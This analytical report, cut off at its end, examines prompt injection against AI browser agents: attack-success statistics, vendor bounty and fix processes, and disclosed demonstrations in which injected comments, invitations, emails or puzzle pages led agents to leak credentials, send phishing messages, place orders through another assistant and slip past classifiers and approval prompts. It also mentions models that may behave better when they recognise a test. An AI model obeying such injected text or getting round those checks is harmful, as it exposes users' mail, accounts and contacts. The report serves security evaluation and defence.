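If no attack succeeds in 123 trials, the number in Anthropic's main test of August 2025, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 2.4%. An agent that fell to one attack in 42 would pass such a test without a failure about 5% of the time. Anthropic's result of zero successful attacks that month came from a separate set of browser-specific attacks. If that set had fewer than 123 trials, the limit would be higher than 2.4%.

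Opus 5 in auto mode had no successful attacks in 1,290 attempts, ten at each of 129 scenarios. Successes cluster in particular scenarios, so ten attempts at one scenario provide much less information than single attempts at ten scenarios. Treating every attempt as independent gives an upper limit of about 0.23% on the success rate. Counting scenarios is more cautious and gives a limit of about 2.3%, which means that up to about one similar scenario in 43 might contain a weakness that ten attempts would expose. For Fable 5.1, with 110 scenarios, the limit is about 2.7%.

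Even these limits apply only to scenarios like those in the environments Anthropic chose for the test. Criminals choose attacks they expect to work, and these may use entry points that the testers did not include. No formula can extend the result to those entry points, or correct for a model that behaves better because it recognises the test.

The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is based on a test in which no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios. The result is impressive, particularly as the same attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios without safeguards, but the headline goes well beyond what 129 scenarios can establish. Anthropic still warns Chrome users that the risk is not zero and that new attacks may fall outside its tests.

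### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A low ASR means less if the attacker could not adapt to the defence, as Nasr and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Anthropic cites the paper in both cards when it warns against relying on fixed tests.

Anthropic's browser test seems to have become less adaptive. In July, Anthropic called it an "internal adaptive evaluation". The September card drops the word "adaptive" and explains that Anthropic first generated the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, then applied them to newer models, so the attacker did not adjust them to Fable 5.1. Anthropic doesn't say whether it generated the July attacks the same way. If it did, the zero attack success rate for Opus 5 shows that auto mode stops strong attacks developed against another model, but not how well it would stop someone working to get past it.

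The September coding results show how much attack success rates can depend on the attacker's strength. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and Anthropic reported results for both versions. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with thinking on.

| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
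|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

The attack success rate for Opus 5 rose from under 3% against the earlier attacker to over 90% against the stronger one, although the models had not changed. Opus 5 also went from second most resistant of the four models to least resistant. The probes still stopped most attempts against Opus 5, but at least one attempt succeeded in every scenario.

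These are coding tasks, so the rates don't directly measure how well Claude in Chrome resists attacks. The test also used the probes as the only injection defence, without auto mode's action classifier. Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a useful stress test rather than a realistic threat, because Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked. But no comparable stress test has been published for the browser, and the earlier coding figures looked reassuring until the stronger attacker was used.

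### Old techniques on newer models

High attack success rates can also mislead. Published studies of agents that use computers have reported rates from 42% to 98%, mostly against models that are now old. Saban, of Patronus AI and the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether the attack techniques from those studies still worked on newer models. He built eight websites, including a bank, a forum and an email service, and wrote 56 attack templates by hand, some of which imitate techniques from earlier studies, including MUZZLE.

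Saban's benchmark has 793 episodes, but 564 of them are single-step tests of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, so the total overstates the evidence about newer models. About 6.5% of the attacks on the older models succeeded, all by persuading the agent to stop before it had finished the user's task. On longer tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 followed none of the injections in 140 episodes. Saban calculates that the true success rate could still be as high as 2.60%. His limit uses a slightly stricter standard than the one above, with a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%.

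The attack success rate is zero only because Saban excluded a banking task whose correct answer had changed during the experiment. That task accounted for both successes in the original 158 episodes. Excluding it is reasonable, but keeping it would give an observed rate of 1.3% and an upper limit of about 4.5%.

Some of the remaining episodes are also weak tests, because an agent that cannot do a task may fail to carry out an attack for the same reason. The agents could complete the user's task in only 28 of the 40 episodes based on earlier studies. By Saban's standard, zero successes in 28 would still be consistent with a true rate as high as about 12%.

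In one experiment, he varied the standing instructions from a strong warning about untrusted pages to advice to follow any notices on the page. Sonnet 4.6 resisted in all 24 episodes, even with the bad advice, so he concludes that its resistance comes from training rather than its instructions.

Saban thinks the earlier studies got higher rates because they optimised the wording of their injections automatically, whereas handwritten versions resemble the attacks that models have learned to reject. To test this, he ran a simple automated attacker that kept random additions to an injection if they helped. It failed in all 100 episodes, but it had only five attempts at each combination of task and attack. BrowseSafe-Adapt, which had up to 64, succeeded on 65% of tasks against the newer GPT-5.5. The two experiments used different tasks and tools, so the gap can't be attributed to the attacker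 alone. Still, Saban's zero success rate mainly shows that copying a known technique by hand is no longer enough.

In a further test of 50 episodes, he repeated an older study of attacks that the agent sees on screen. The agents attempted the attacker's task in one of 30 episodes with pop-ups and in five of 20 with text in the page's own content. In most of those five, a login page in the test environment then stopped the agent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that most injections on the live web were also in ordinary page content, so the five in 20 may be more relevant to real browsing than the zero in 140, although it comes from a smaller test.

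The same models did much worse as coding agents. Saban gave them malicious skill files, documents that tell an agent how to do a job. The most effective attack succeeded in all 40 episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 with GPT-5.4. He concludes that developers have trained these models to resist injections mainly where researchers test them most, in browsers. That may be right, but the two settings aren't fully comparable, because an agent is supposed to follow a skill file but should treat a web page only as information.

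Saban also checked whether anyone could repeat six earlier studies. He reports that four of them attacked models that are no longer available and did not publish their optimised injections, which would make their results impossible to reproduce exactly. However, his own table lists the models in some of those four studies as partly available. Even so, other researchers cannot check an ASR or rerun the attack on a newer model without the injections, although publishing working injections also helps criminals.

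### Comparing vendors

OpenAI, Google and Perplexity have not published comparable rates for their browser agents. Perplexity's researchers have published detailed results for detectors and for language models in a sandbox, but not for Comet with all its defences on.

The closest thing to a common test is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI testing bodies and several developers. Gray Swan took the attacks from public competitions, selecting ones that worked against several models. In the version that Anthropic reported in July, there was a 2.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Opus 5. The figure was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the lowest among other companies' models, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

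By September, Gray Swan had added more attacks and scenarios, and the figure for Opus 5 had risen to 4.8%. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0%. The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

Claude's lead is large, and Anthropic's choice of settings probably doesn't explain it, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without defences specific to prompt injection, while the other companies' models may have had them. The competitions introduce a less obvious bias, because contestants tailor attacks to the models they face, and those models tend to score worse afterwards. Anthropic therefore left those models out of its September comparison.

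The benchmark uses a fixed list of attacks and has no separate category for browsing. It also tests models rather than products, so it leaves out Chrome's origin limits and alignment critic, and Anthropic's auto mode. Gemini 3.7 Flash's 9.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often an attack would succeed against Gemini in Chrome. A useful comparison of products would need an outside team to run the same adaptive attacker against each complete browser, with the same goals and number of attempts.

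## From a discovered attack to a shipped fix

When a red team or an outside researcher finds an attack that works, the vendor has to stop it before criminals use it widely. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other office applications. Google learns of new attacks from its human and automated red teams, from outside researchers it pays for reports, and from public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether they already know about it, record its technique and impact, and assign it to an owner. They then generate variants of it, update the defences and measure the result.

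Companies handle ordinary software bugs in much the same order, and agentic browsers have these bugs too. According to CyberScoop, the security firm LayerX found that any other Chrome extension could send instructions to Claude's extension, because the code did not check who was running the script that sent them. A programmer can fix that by adding the check. But if instructions injected into an email cause a model to forward the user's mail, there may be no line of code to correct, since every program involved may have worked as intended.

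### Reproducing the attack

For an ordinary Chrome bug, Google wants numbered steps and the smallest test file that triggers the fault, which its staff can then run in an automated test system. According to Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, a report without enough information to reproduce the bug is not "actionable", and only the first actionable report can earn a reward.

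Some ordinary bugs are intermittent too, such as those that depend on which of two operations finishes first. But with an injection, the model may respond differently each time to the same page, and the page and the user's request are rarely the same. For example, another user has different messages in her inbox and words her request differently.

A few failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that an injection doesn't work. If an injection works 20% of the time and attempts are independent, a tester who tries it five times has about a 33% chance of seeing no success, and might wrongly dismiss the report. She needs 14 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Google's mirror dimension makes repeated attempts more useful because every run starts from an identical state, but the model may still behave differently from run to run.

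### What vendors pay for

OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It rewards reports of third-party text that hijacks a user's agent, including a browser agent, and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. To qualify, the attack must work at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and the announcement gives no payment amounts.

It also doesn't specify how many attempts OpenAI makes. With ten independent attempts, an injection with a true success rate of 60% would miss the threshold about 17% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would meet it about 37% of the time. Strong attacks can exceed the threshold by a wider margin, as MUZZLE's did against agents without dedicated defences.

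The threshold saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes unreliable attacks that would still be worthwhile for a criminal who can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. OpenAI may still fix such a weakness, but researchers have less reason to report it.

Google offers up to $20,000 for serious vulnerabilities that breach the security boundaries of Chrome's agent. Parker announced the amount in December 2025, and Berschadski gave the same maximum in August 2026. The word "boundaries" suggests that Google is most interested in attacks that get past a structural limit, for example by taking the agent to an origin the task does not need. An injection that adds the wrong item to the basket at a permitted shop might not qualify.

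The payment is modest compared with what Google has offered for other Chrome flaws. A March 2025 copy of Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which predates the agentic scope, lists up to $30,000 for bypassing Site Isolation and up to $250,000 for the most serious memory errors. Parker considers a hijacked agent with no origin limits effectively a Site Isolation bypass. SecurityWeek reported that Google has since cut its standard Chrome payments significantly, so the difference may now be smaller. The older rules required the best reports to be "reliably reproducible" but set no percentage.

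Google has a separate reward programme for its AI products. It pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for theft of sensitive data, according to SecurityWeek.

Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 is harder to apply to prompt injection, which it never mentions by name. The policy covers vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code. It requires reproducible steps and a working demonstration, but sets no minimum success rate. It excludes problems with "model content and responses", such as jailbreaks and hallucinations, and directs researchers to a separate email address for those. An injection that makes Claude in Chrome leak a user's mail could be covered or excluded, since the model's response causes the leak but the harm is a breach of security.

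Anthropic also pays only one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. The cause is usually clear in ordinary code, but two injections on different sites might count as separate weaknesses or as two examples of the same one, a model treating data as instructions. On the second view, only the first researcher to report an injection would earn a bounty.

Perplexity's head of communications told PPC Land that the company has "a pretty robust bounty program", but the statement doesn't specify the programme's scope, payments or reproducibility threshold. Perplexity also commissioned the security company Trail of Bits to audit Comet before its launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), Trail of Bits' account of the audit, describes four injection techniques that extracted private information from Gmail.

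Vendors don't always treat outside reports consistently. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) says that Perplexity raised its classification of a Comet weakness after the initial disclosure, but ActiveFence sells security products and so has an interest in the matter. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) says that in July 2026 Anthropic declined a report about Claude Desktop's built-in browser, then accepted another company's report filed a day later. The article does not say how similar the two reports were.

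### Judging severity and limiting the harm

The severity of an ordinary bug depends largely on what the faulty code can reach, but an injection's severity also depends on which accounts the user is logged in to. An instruction to forward mail achieves nothing when the browser is in logged-out mode, but could expose ten years of correspondence when it is using the user's everyday profile.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that use agents, recommends judging severity by what the attack changed, what is still active and whether other systems may be exposed. A blocked attempt to forward mail is therefore less serious than a successful one. This is sensible for a company dealing with one incident, but a vendor also has to consider how often the injection works and how many users might encounter it, because an attempt that is blocked on one account may succeed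 on another.

The guide divides the response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. Responders stop the agent's work and remove the narrowest capability that poses a risk. They then repair what they can, though they can't undo some harms, such as a recipient reading a confidential email. Finally, they use the incident to improve their rules or tests.

Stopping the agent and revoking its access are separate steps. Suppose a hijacked agent has connected an outside service to the user's mailbox, giving the service a token to read her mail. The token stays valid after the agent's task is stopped. Revoking the agent's credentials may not stop work already under way. OpenAI recommends automating only containment steps that people have approved in advance, and leaving ambiguous incidents to human responders.

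A vendor can also protect every user at once with a new rule. Gavish describes a central policy engine in Workspace that controls user confirmations, how web addresses are cleaned and how tools can be chained. Engineers can reconfigure it without retraining anything. For an immediate threat, they can add a "point fix", such as a pattern that blocks matching text.

### Choosing a fix

A point fix can contain an attack while the team works on a more durable one. Gavish confirms that configuration changes are faster than retraining models, but doesn't say how long either takes. The rest of the table is a judgement based on how each fix works.

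| Fix | Speed | Durability |
|---|---|---|
| New block rule | Very fast, because it needs only a configuration change | Reliable for whatever it matches, but useless against anything else |
| Changed instructions in the model's context | Fast, apart from testing | Can cover rewordings, but only if the model follows the instructions |
| Updated classifier | Slower, because it needs new examples and retraining | Can catch similar attacks, but an adaptive attacker may find ones that pass |
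| Retrained planning model | Probably slowest | Can resist a whole family of attacks, but without a guarantee |
| Withdrawn feature | Fast if the vendor has built a switch | Complete while the feature stays off, but users lose it |

A block rule lasts longer if it targets an attack's outcome rather than its wording. Attackers can evade a rule that matches an injection's text by rewording it, but a rule that makes the browser ask the user before sending private mail to a new address works for any wording. That rule will also interrupt many legitimate tasks, so a team in a hurry may prefer the narrower one.

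To update a classifier, Google first needs many variants of the attack it discovered. Gavish says a tool called Simula generates them, and the team divides them into a training set and a validation set. The team trains the classifier on the first set and tests whether it recognises the attacks in the second, which it has not seen. This guards against simple memorisation, but Simula generates both sets, so good results don't show that the classifier would recognise a quite different version written by a person.

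Google uses the same synthetic attacks to revise the instructions for defences that rely on a language model. Engineers change the wording, measure how well the defence performs and try again, without retraining the model.

Vendors rarely want to withdraw a feature, though OpenAI's guide advises companies to have an emergency way to disable a risky capability. Anthropic avoided some of that problem by releasing Claude in Chrome slowly, starting with 1,000 users in August 2025 because some vulnerabilities still needed fixing. Three months later, it opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan, citing improved resistance to injection as part of the reason.

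### OpenAI's update to Atlas

In December 2025, OpenAI released a security update for Atlas that combined several of these fixes. OpenAI's automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injections, so the company retrained the browser agent and strengthened the safeguards around it. All Atlas users already had the new model when OpenAI announced the update.

OpenAI retrained the agent through adversarial training. The company runs its best automated attacker against the current agent and prioritises the attacks that succeed. It then trains the agent to ignore the injected instructions and keep to the user's request. The attacker can then search for ways to beat the new version of the agent. Because the attacker keeps changing, the agent is less able to do well just by memorising a fixed list of attacks.

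The resignation letter shows why OpenAI wanted more than a block rule. A filter for emails about resigning would have stopped that demonstration, but the attacker could have asked for a bank transfer instead. Training is meant to teach the agent the broader lesson that an email in the inbox has no authority to change its task, but the model may learn something narrower, such as rejecting only messages that resemble the training attacks.

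OpenAI also used the attacker's records of successful attacks to improve safeguards outside the model, including monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's context. A full record shows each point where another safeguard could have stopped the attack. If real criminals use a new technique, OpenAI can imitate it and put it through the same process.

The update shows that a vendor can retrain and distribute an agent in response to a discovered attack, but not how much safer users became, because OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before and after it. OpenAI also did not say how long the fix took, which safeguards it changed or whether the new model became worse at ordinary tasks.

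Outsiders also have less information than they would about an ordinary browser fix. When Chrome ships a fix for an exploitable bug in its stable version, it gives the bug a public identifier, called a CVE number. It usually opens the bug report to the public 14 weeks after engineers finish the fix. A company can check whether it has the fix by comparing its browser version with the release notes. To check the Atlas update, it would have had to rerun the attacks, and OpenAI described only one of them.

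OpenAI does not expect this work to end. It says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning the same month. The agency advised organisations to reduce the risk and limit the damage.

### Regression tests and updates in Chrome

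After fixing a bug, engineers normally keep a regression test, which fails if the bug comes back. An injection may start working again even if nobody changes the defence that stopped it, because a new planning model or a change in its instructions can alter how the agent reads the same page.

This is one reason Chrome's team reruns its collection of attacks when engineers change the browser. A rise in the attack success rate can show the team, before release, that a change has weakened the agent.

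Small changes in the attack success rate are hard to interpret. Suppose Chrome runs 1,000 independent attacks and the true success rate is 2%. The team would expect 20 successes, but chance alone would usually produce between about 12 and 29. An increase from 20 to 26 might therefore be due to chance, while a modest but real regression could go unnoticed. Running each attack many times would help, but it would slow feedback. The overall rate can also hide a serious failure, since one old attack that starts working every time might raise it by only a tenth of a percentage point.

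Google measures a particular defence in Workspace by running the same simulated attacks with the defence on and off. This is fairer than comparing last month's product with this month's, because other things may have changed in between. Google also advises developers to check that a fix does not reduce the agent's capabilities unnecessarily. Attack tests alone would not reveal this, since an agent that refuses to read email would pass every test for injected email.

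Once a fix is ready, Chrome's automatic updates can deliver it without waiting for users to act. Parker says this gets fixes out "very quickly", but gives no typical time from discovery to release. Help Net Security reports that Cursor, a coding assistant with a built-in browser, took three weeks to patch a flaw that let hidden instructions on a web page trigger commands on the user's computer, though the attack didn't work every time.

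Automatic updates work best for changes in the browser's code, such as a new check on addresses. If a model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can replace it without updating the browser. Either way, the new version protects users only against attacks it can recognise or contain, so the team has to keep generating attack variants after the release.

### Looking for attacks on real users

Vendors also watch for injections that their own tests missed. Google advises developers of browser agents to combine live alerts with later analysis of logs, because attacks often make an agent behave abnormally. An alert might go off when a task uses far more tokens than expected. Trends and user complaints can provide other clues.

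This kind of monitoring should work best against conspicuous attacks. An agent that opens 50 pages during a simple booking will stand out, but one that sends a single extra email while handling an inbox may not. OpenAI says it looks for potential attacks across its services and monitors emerging patterns of abuse. It has not said how many attacks on Atlas users this has uncovered.

Scans of public websites give some idea of what attackers are trying. In April 2026, Google's threat intelligence teams reported searching Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. They first looked for phrases common in known injections, then used Gemini to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it seemed out of place, and had people review the results. The early searches mostly found harmless text, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt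 injection.

Many of the real injections were harmless too. Some were pranks that changed an assistant's tone, and others asked it to include useful context in a summary. Businesses tried to make assistants recommend them over their competitors. An injection on one site was meant to keep AI agents away by luring them to a page that never finished loading. The teams found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete files, but most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

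Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The search relied on known phrases and would have missed injections with unusual wording. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more for an attacker and AI has made attacks cheaper to prepare.

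Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares these results with a study by the security company Forcepoint. Neither study found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains, which it interprets as a sign of organised tools. Site owners copying a public example could produce the same pattern.

Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, so it misses some of the places where a browser agent is most exposed. The BrowseSafe++ collection covers some of these places because it came from pages a deployed agent had read. But neither collection shows how often injections on the live web succeeded against users' agents.

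### Reconstructing an incident

If an attack succeeds, the user or her employer has to work out what the agent did. Chrome shows a work log describing each step as the agent takes it, and the user can pause the task or take over. Berschadski says Chrome's browsing history labels pages the agent opened in the background as agent actions. Chrome Enterprise Premium's data-transfer controls also inspect data as the agent transfers it.

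In the example of the injected supplier's enquiry, an employee might discover a day later that her agent had forwarded confidential mail. The browsing history may show that the agent opened her webmail, and the work log may show that it searched the mailbox after reading the enquiry. But the forwarding happened inside a page that was already open, so it may have left no separate entry in the history. The mail service will have a record of the message but will probably attribute it to the employee, because the agent used her signed-in session. Berschadski doesn't say how long Chrome keeps the work log or whether a company's security staff can retrieve it.

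OpenAI's guide recommends that companies give agents their own identities so that investigators can distinguish an agent's actions from an employee's. It also recommends that logs, at a minimum, connect the person who started the task with the agent, its actions and their destinations, any approvals and the final result. The logs should also distinguish blocked attempts from completed actions. An agent's own account is not enough to establish which occurred, since Chen, Liu and colleagues found agents that carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it.

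Logging everything the agent read would make an investigation easier, but it would also create a second copy of the employee's private mail. OpenAI therefore advises companies to minimise or redact sensitive content and keep references to it instead. A reference to the supplier's email is enough if the email is still in the mailbox. If the injection was in an advert or a review that the attacker has since removed, the company may know exactly what its agent did but have no copy of the attack for the vendor to reproduce.

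## Disclosed attacks and what the vendors did

Outside researchers who break a product often publish the dates of their exchanges with the vendor, and these timelines can be more informative about a fix than the vendor's announcement. The attacks they describe are demonstrations that used the researchers' own accounts, test pages and planted files, and the researchers reported no real victims.

Most of those who reported the attacks also have a commercial interest. Brave makes a rival browser and was developing its own browser agent when it reported on Comet. Zenity sells security for AI agents, and LayerX sells protection for AI browsers. Palo Alto Networks promotes its own browser in the article that describes the flaw it found in Chrome. Their broad claims about agentic browsers therefore deserve some caution. Their demonstrations are easier to trust, because vendors confirmed or fixed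 several of the flaws.

### Comet's early fixes

On 25 July 2025, Brave told Perplexity that an attacker could take over Comet with a comment on Reddit. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a user who asks Comet to summarise a Reddit discussion in which one comment contains an injection she can't see. The agent collects her email address and a one-time login code from her Gmail, then posts both in a reply to the comment, where the attacker can use them to take over her Perplexity account. Comet had passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request, on the assumption that the model would only summarise it.

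Perplexity acknowledged the report and released a first fix within two days. Brave retested the next day and found the fix incomplete. By 13 August the attack no longer seemed to work, and Brave published its findings a week later. It then updated the post because further testing showed that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack.

Chaikin and Sahib don't explain what Perplexity changed. If the fix relied on the model's judgement, the first failure and the misleading retest on 13 August are not surprising.

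Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) reports that an attacker could also hide instructions in an image of the page. Brave told Perplexity about this on 1 October and published it on 21 October, along with a separate weakness in Fellou, another agentic browser. Willison (2025) noted that Brave's post left it unclear whether either company had fixed the weakness in its browser.

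Chaikin and Sahib recommended separating the user's request from page content, checking each action against the request, and asking the user before sensitive steps. Google announced similar protections for Chrome four months later. Chaikin and Sahib also asked why a browser needs to be able to open a user's email when the user only wants a summary of a Reddit discussion. If Comet had summarized pages without being able to act, as Firefox does, the comment could have distorted the summary but could not have made Comet open the user's email.

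### Keeping Comet out of local files

In October 2025, Zenity reported a more serious attack on Comet that began with a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, instructions in the invitation led the agent to search the files on her computer. It opened one containing credentials, which the researchers had planted, and sent the contents to a website they controlled. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes two versions of the attack, one in which Comet warned the user after sending the data and another in which it worked in the background without warning her.

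Most browsers can open files stored on the user's computer, which is normally safe because only the user can tell them to. In Comet, the agent could also open private files if it interpreted its task as requiring them, and an attacker could influence that interpretation through the invitation. Zenity calls this "intent collision" because the agent merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into a single plan.

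Perplexity classified the weakness as critical. On 23 January 2026, it released a fixed rule that stops the agent from opening local files, whatever the model proposes, but still lets the user open them. Four days later, Zenity reported that the agent could get round the rule by using a different form of address for the same files. Perplexity started work on a fix the same day and released a further patch on 11 February. On 13 February, 114 days after the original report, Zenity confirmed that the patch worked.

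The first version of this rule failed, as had the first fix for Brave's attack, but this failure was much easier to correct because Zenity could identify exactly which addresses the rule had missed and Perplexity could add them. After that, protection no longer depended on how the model interpreted an invitation.

The rule blocks access to the files, but an invitation can still hijack the agent, which could then try to read the user's webmail or change her accounts. Perplexity also made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation before sensitive actions. Zenity Labs considers this change useful but "soft", because it still depends on the model.

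Zenity (2026), in the March announcement of these findings, described another attack on Comet and grouped it with the first under the name PleaseFix. The hijacked agent used its permitted access to the password manager 1Password to steal credentials or take over the user's account. A rule about local files would not obviously prevent this. According to Zenity, 1Password confirmed that the cause lay in Perplexity's browser, not in its own product, and Perplexity fixed the underlying problem before the announcement. The announcement does not describe the fix.

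To develop the calendar attack, the researchers set up one Google account as the attacker and another as the victim, then refined the invitation until it worked reliably with many ordinary user requests. A real victim would need to receive it only once. Zenity Labs notes that this repeated testing creates noticeable activity, which gives the vendor a chance to detect the attacker before a real attack.

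### The same attack on six products

Two days before Zenity's report, LayerX had told Perplexity about an attack it calls BioShocking, after the video game *BioShock*. The attack begins when a user asks her agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. As the agent plays, it comes to accept the game's fictional rules. The last step of the puzzle leads it to the user's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and the agent gives her login credentials to the attacker. The attack defeats the assumption that an agent will always treat its actions as having real consequences.

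LayerX reported that the attack worked on all six products it tried: Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. The credentials were in a plain text file that LayerX had created for the test. The victim also has to do more than in Brave's attack, since she must visit the attacker's page and tell her agent to play the game, which is a much less ordinary request than summarising a Reddit discussion.

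LayerX reported the problem to most of the vendors in October 2025 and to Anthropic in late January 2026. It lists the weakness as fixed in Atlas and gives the status for Claude in Chrome as "patch failed". It says that Perplexity closed or ignored the report, and that the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied.

These labels are LayerX's own, and it gives no supporting details, such as how many times it retested either product or what OpenAI changed in Atlas. A failed patch could mean that Anthropic's change had no effect, or that the attack still worked occasionally. In January 2026, Zenity reported a different attack on Atlas that also persuaded the agent that its actions weren't real. If OpenAI's fix was already in place, it blocked LayerX's game but not the broader technique. The published dates don't show whether it was in place by then.

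OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, credits the exploit to both LayerX and the University of Washington. LayerX mentions only its own researchers, so the entry has probably merged their work with Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study of the same-origin policy.

LayerX suggests that browsers ask the user before an agent copies data from a site where the user is signed in. This would probably have interrupted the attack, because a request to copy something from GitHub would look odd in the middle of a puzzle. LayerX also recommends limiting what the agent can reach during a task. Chrome's origin limits are intended to do this, but LayerX did not test Gemini in Chrome.

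### Atlas and Amazon's assistant

Zenity presented a larger set of attacks on 5 August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists the targets as Atlas, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet and Microsoft Edge. "Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to click on anything malicious, but still has to give the agent an ordinary task. Zenity published detailed accounts of the attacks on Atlas and Claude in Chrome the same day.

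Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* calls Atlas the most hardened agentic browser its researchers had tested. OpenAI had barred the agent from local files from the start, so the attack that worked on Comet would not work on Atlas. The researchers instead planted a comment under a popular post on X. When a user asked Atlas to sign her up for a newsletter mentioned in the discussion, the comment sent the agent to a site the researchers controlled. The agent then opened her WhatsApp account in the browser and sent a phishing message to every contact. The messages would be unusually convincing because they came from someone the recipients knew.

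The attack had to pass four safeguards to get that far. One classifier judged whether a page looked malicious, another looked for prompt injections, and a third judged whether the user meant to act on a sensitive site. Atlas also had a standing instruction to ask the user before sending a message. All four depended on a model's judgement, and the researchers found a way past each. Two of the classifiers had blind spots like those Zhang and colleagues measured in other detectors.

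The fourth safeguard was user approval. OpenAI had said that its agents were designed to ask before actions such as sending an email, which could mean either that code enforced this or that the model was instructed to do it. According to Zenity Labs, it was an instruction to the model, at least for WhatsApp messages. The injection persuaded the agent that the user had already given her approval, so it never asked her.

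Atlas did, however, mark WhatsApp as sensitive and keep a red indicator on the screen while it sent the messages. A user who was watching might have stopped the attack, but people often use an agent so that they can do something else.

In a second demonstration, a similar comment led Atlas to Amazon, where it filled the basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, but it would not click the final purchase button. The researchers tried for a couple of days to make it click and never succeeded. They inferred from these failures that OpenAI had blocked the click in code. Atlas had also stopped abruptly on its way to WhatsApp, and the cause turned out to be a classifier.

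Atlas completed the purchase without the button by asking Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping assistant, which can order whatever is in the customer's basket. Rufus placed the order because the request came from the customer's signed-in account. It then told her that an Xbox was on its way, though the order was for a tablet. No injection reached Rufus, which worked as Amazon had built it to. The mistake was to assume that a purchase could happen only through the button.

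Zenity reported both attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026. On 17 February, OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks" and said it was actively working on resistance to prompt injection, but it did not release a patch. Zenity's explanation is that the weakness is part of the design, since an agentic browser has to read content and act on it. Zenity's timeline does not list any report to Amazon, although Amazon could require its own confirmation before Rufus places an order.

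OpenAI had announced its retrained Atlas agent in December, a few weeks before the report. Zenity does not say which version it attacked, so the attack's success does not necessarily mean the retraining failed. Atlas stopped working four days after the Black Hat presentation. Zenity's post does not report any tests of the ChatGPT app or the Chrome extension that replaced Atlas.

### Claude and the malicious email

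In the attack on Claude in Chrome, the user asked Claude to summarise her recent emails, and hidden instructions in one of them got it to run the attacker's code in her browser. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* reports that the code copied her inbox, gave the attacker access to her Google Drive files, and helped take over her Slack, X and Claude.ai accounts. Claude still produced the summary, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

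The attack relied on a tool that lets Claude run code inside whatever page it has open. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had warned about this ability, and Zenity showed that an email could trigger it. The safeguard depended on Claude recognising dangerous code by reading it. Claude refused obviously harmful code, but it could not see everything that innocent-looking code would load.

The extension's ask-before-acting mode didn't prevent this, because the code tool ran without separate approval for each site. The attack could reach Google Drive only if the user approved a plan that included Drive. She saw that request, but it looked reasonable alongside her own task.

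Zenity reported the first part of this work on 27 December 2025, and Anthropic's bounty programme closed the report a month later as "informative", a label for reports that need no fix. Zenity had sent a second report on 12 January that demonstrated the account takeovers. HackerOne, which handles the submissions, closed it the next day as a duplicate, and Anthropic later ruled it ineligible for its disclosure programme. In August, SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported that the weaknesses in both Claude and Atlas remained unpatched.

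Zenity's result is hard to compare with Anthropic's own attack success rates, because Zenity doesn't say which Claude model it attacked most recently or how often the attack worked. One attack can work reliably even if the average success rate across attacks is very low, so Zenity's post doesn't show that Claude is generally easy to hijack.

Callahan (2026) writes in *PleaseFix* that some vendors declined to patch. That description fits Anthropic's decision better than OpenAI's, since OpenAI acknowledged the risk and described it as something to reduce over time.

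### Attacks by a malicious extension

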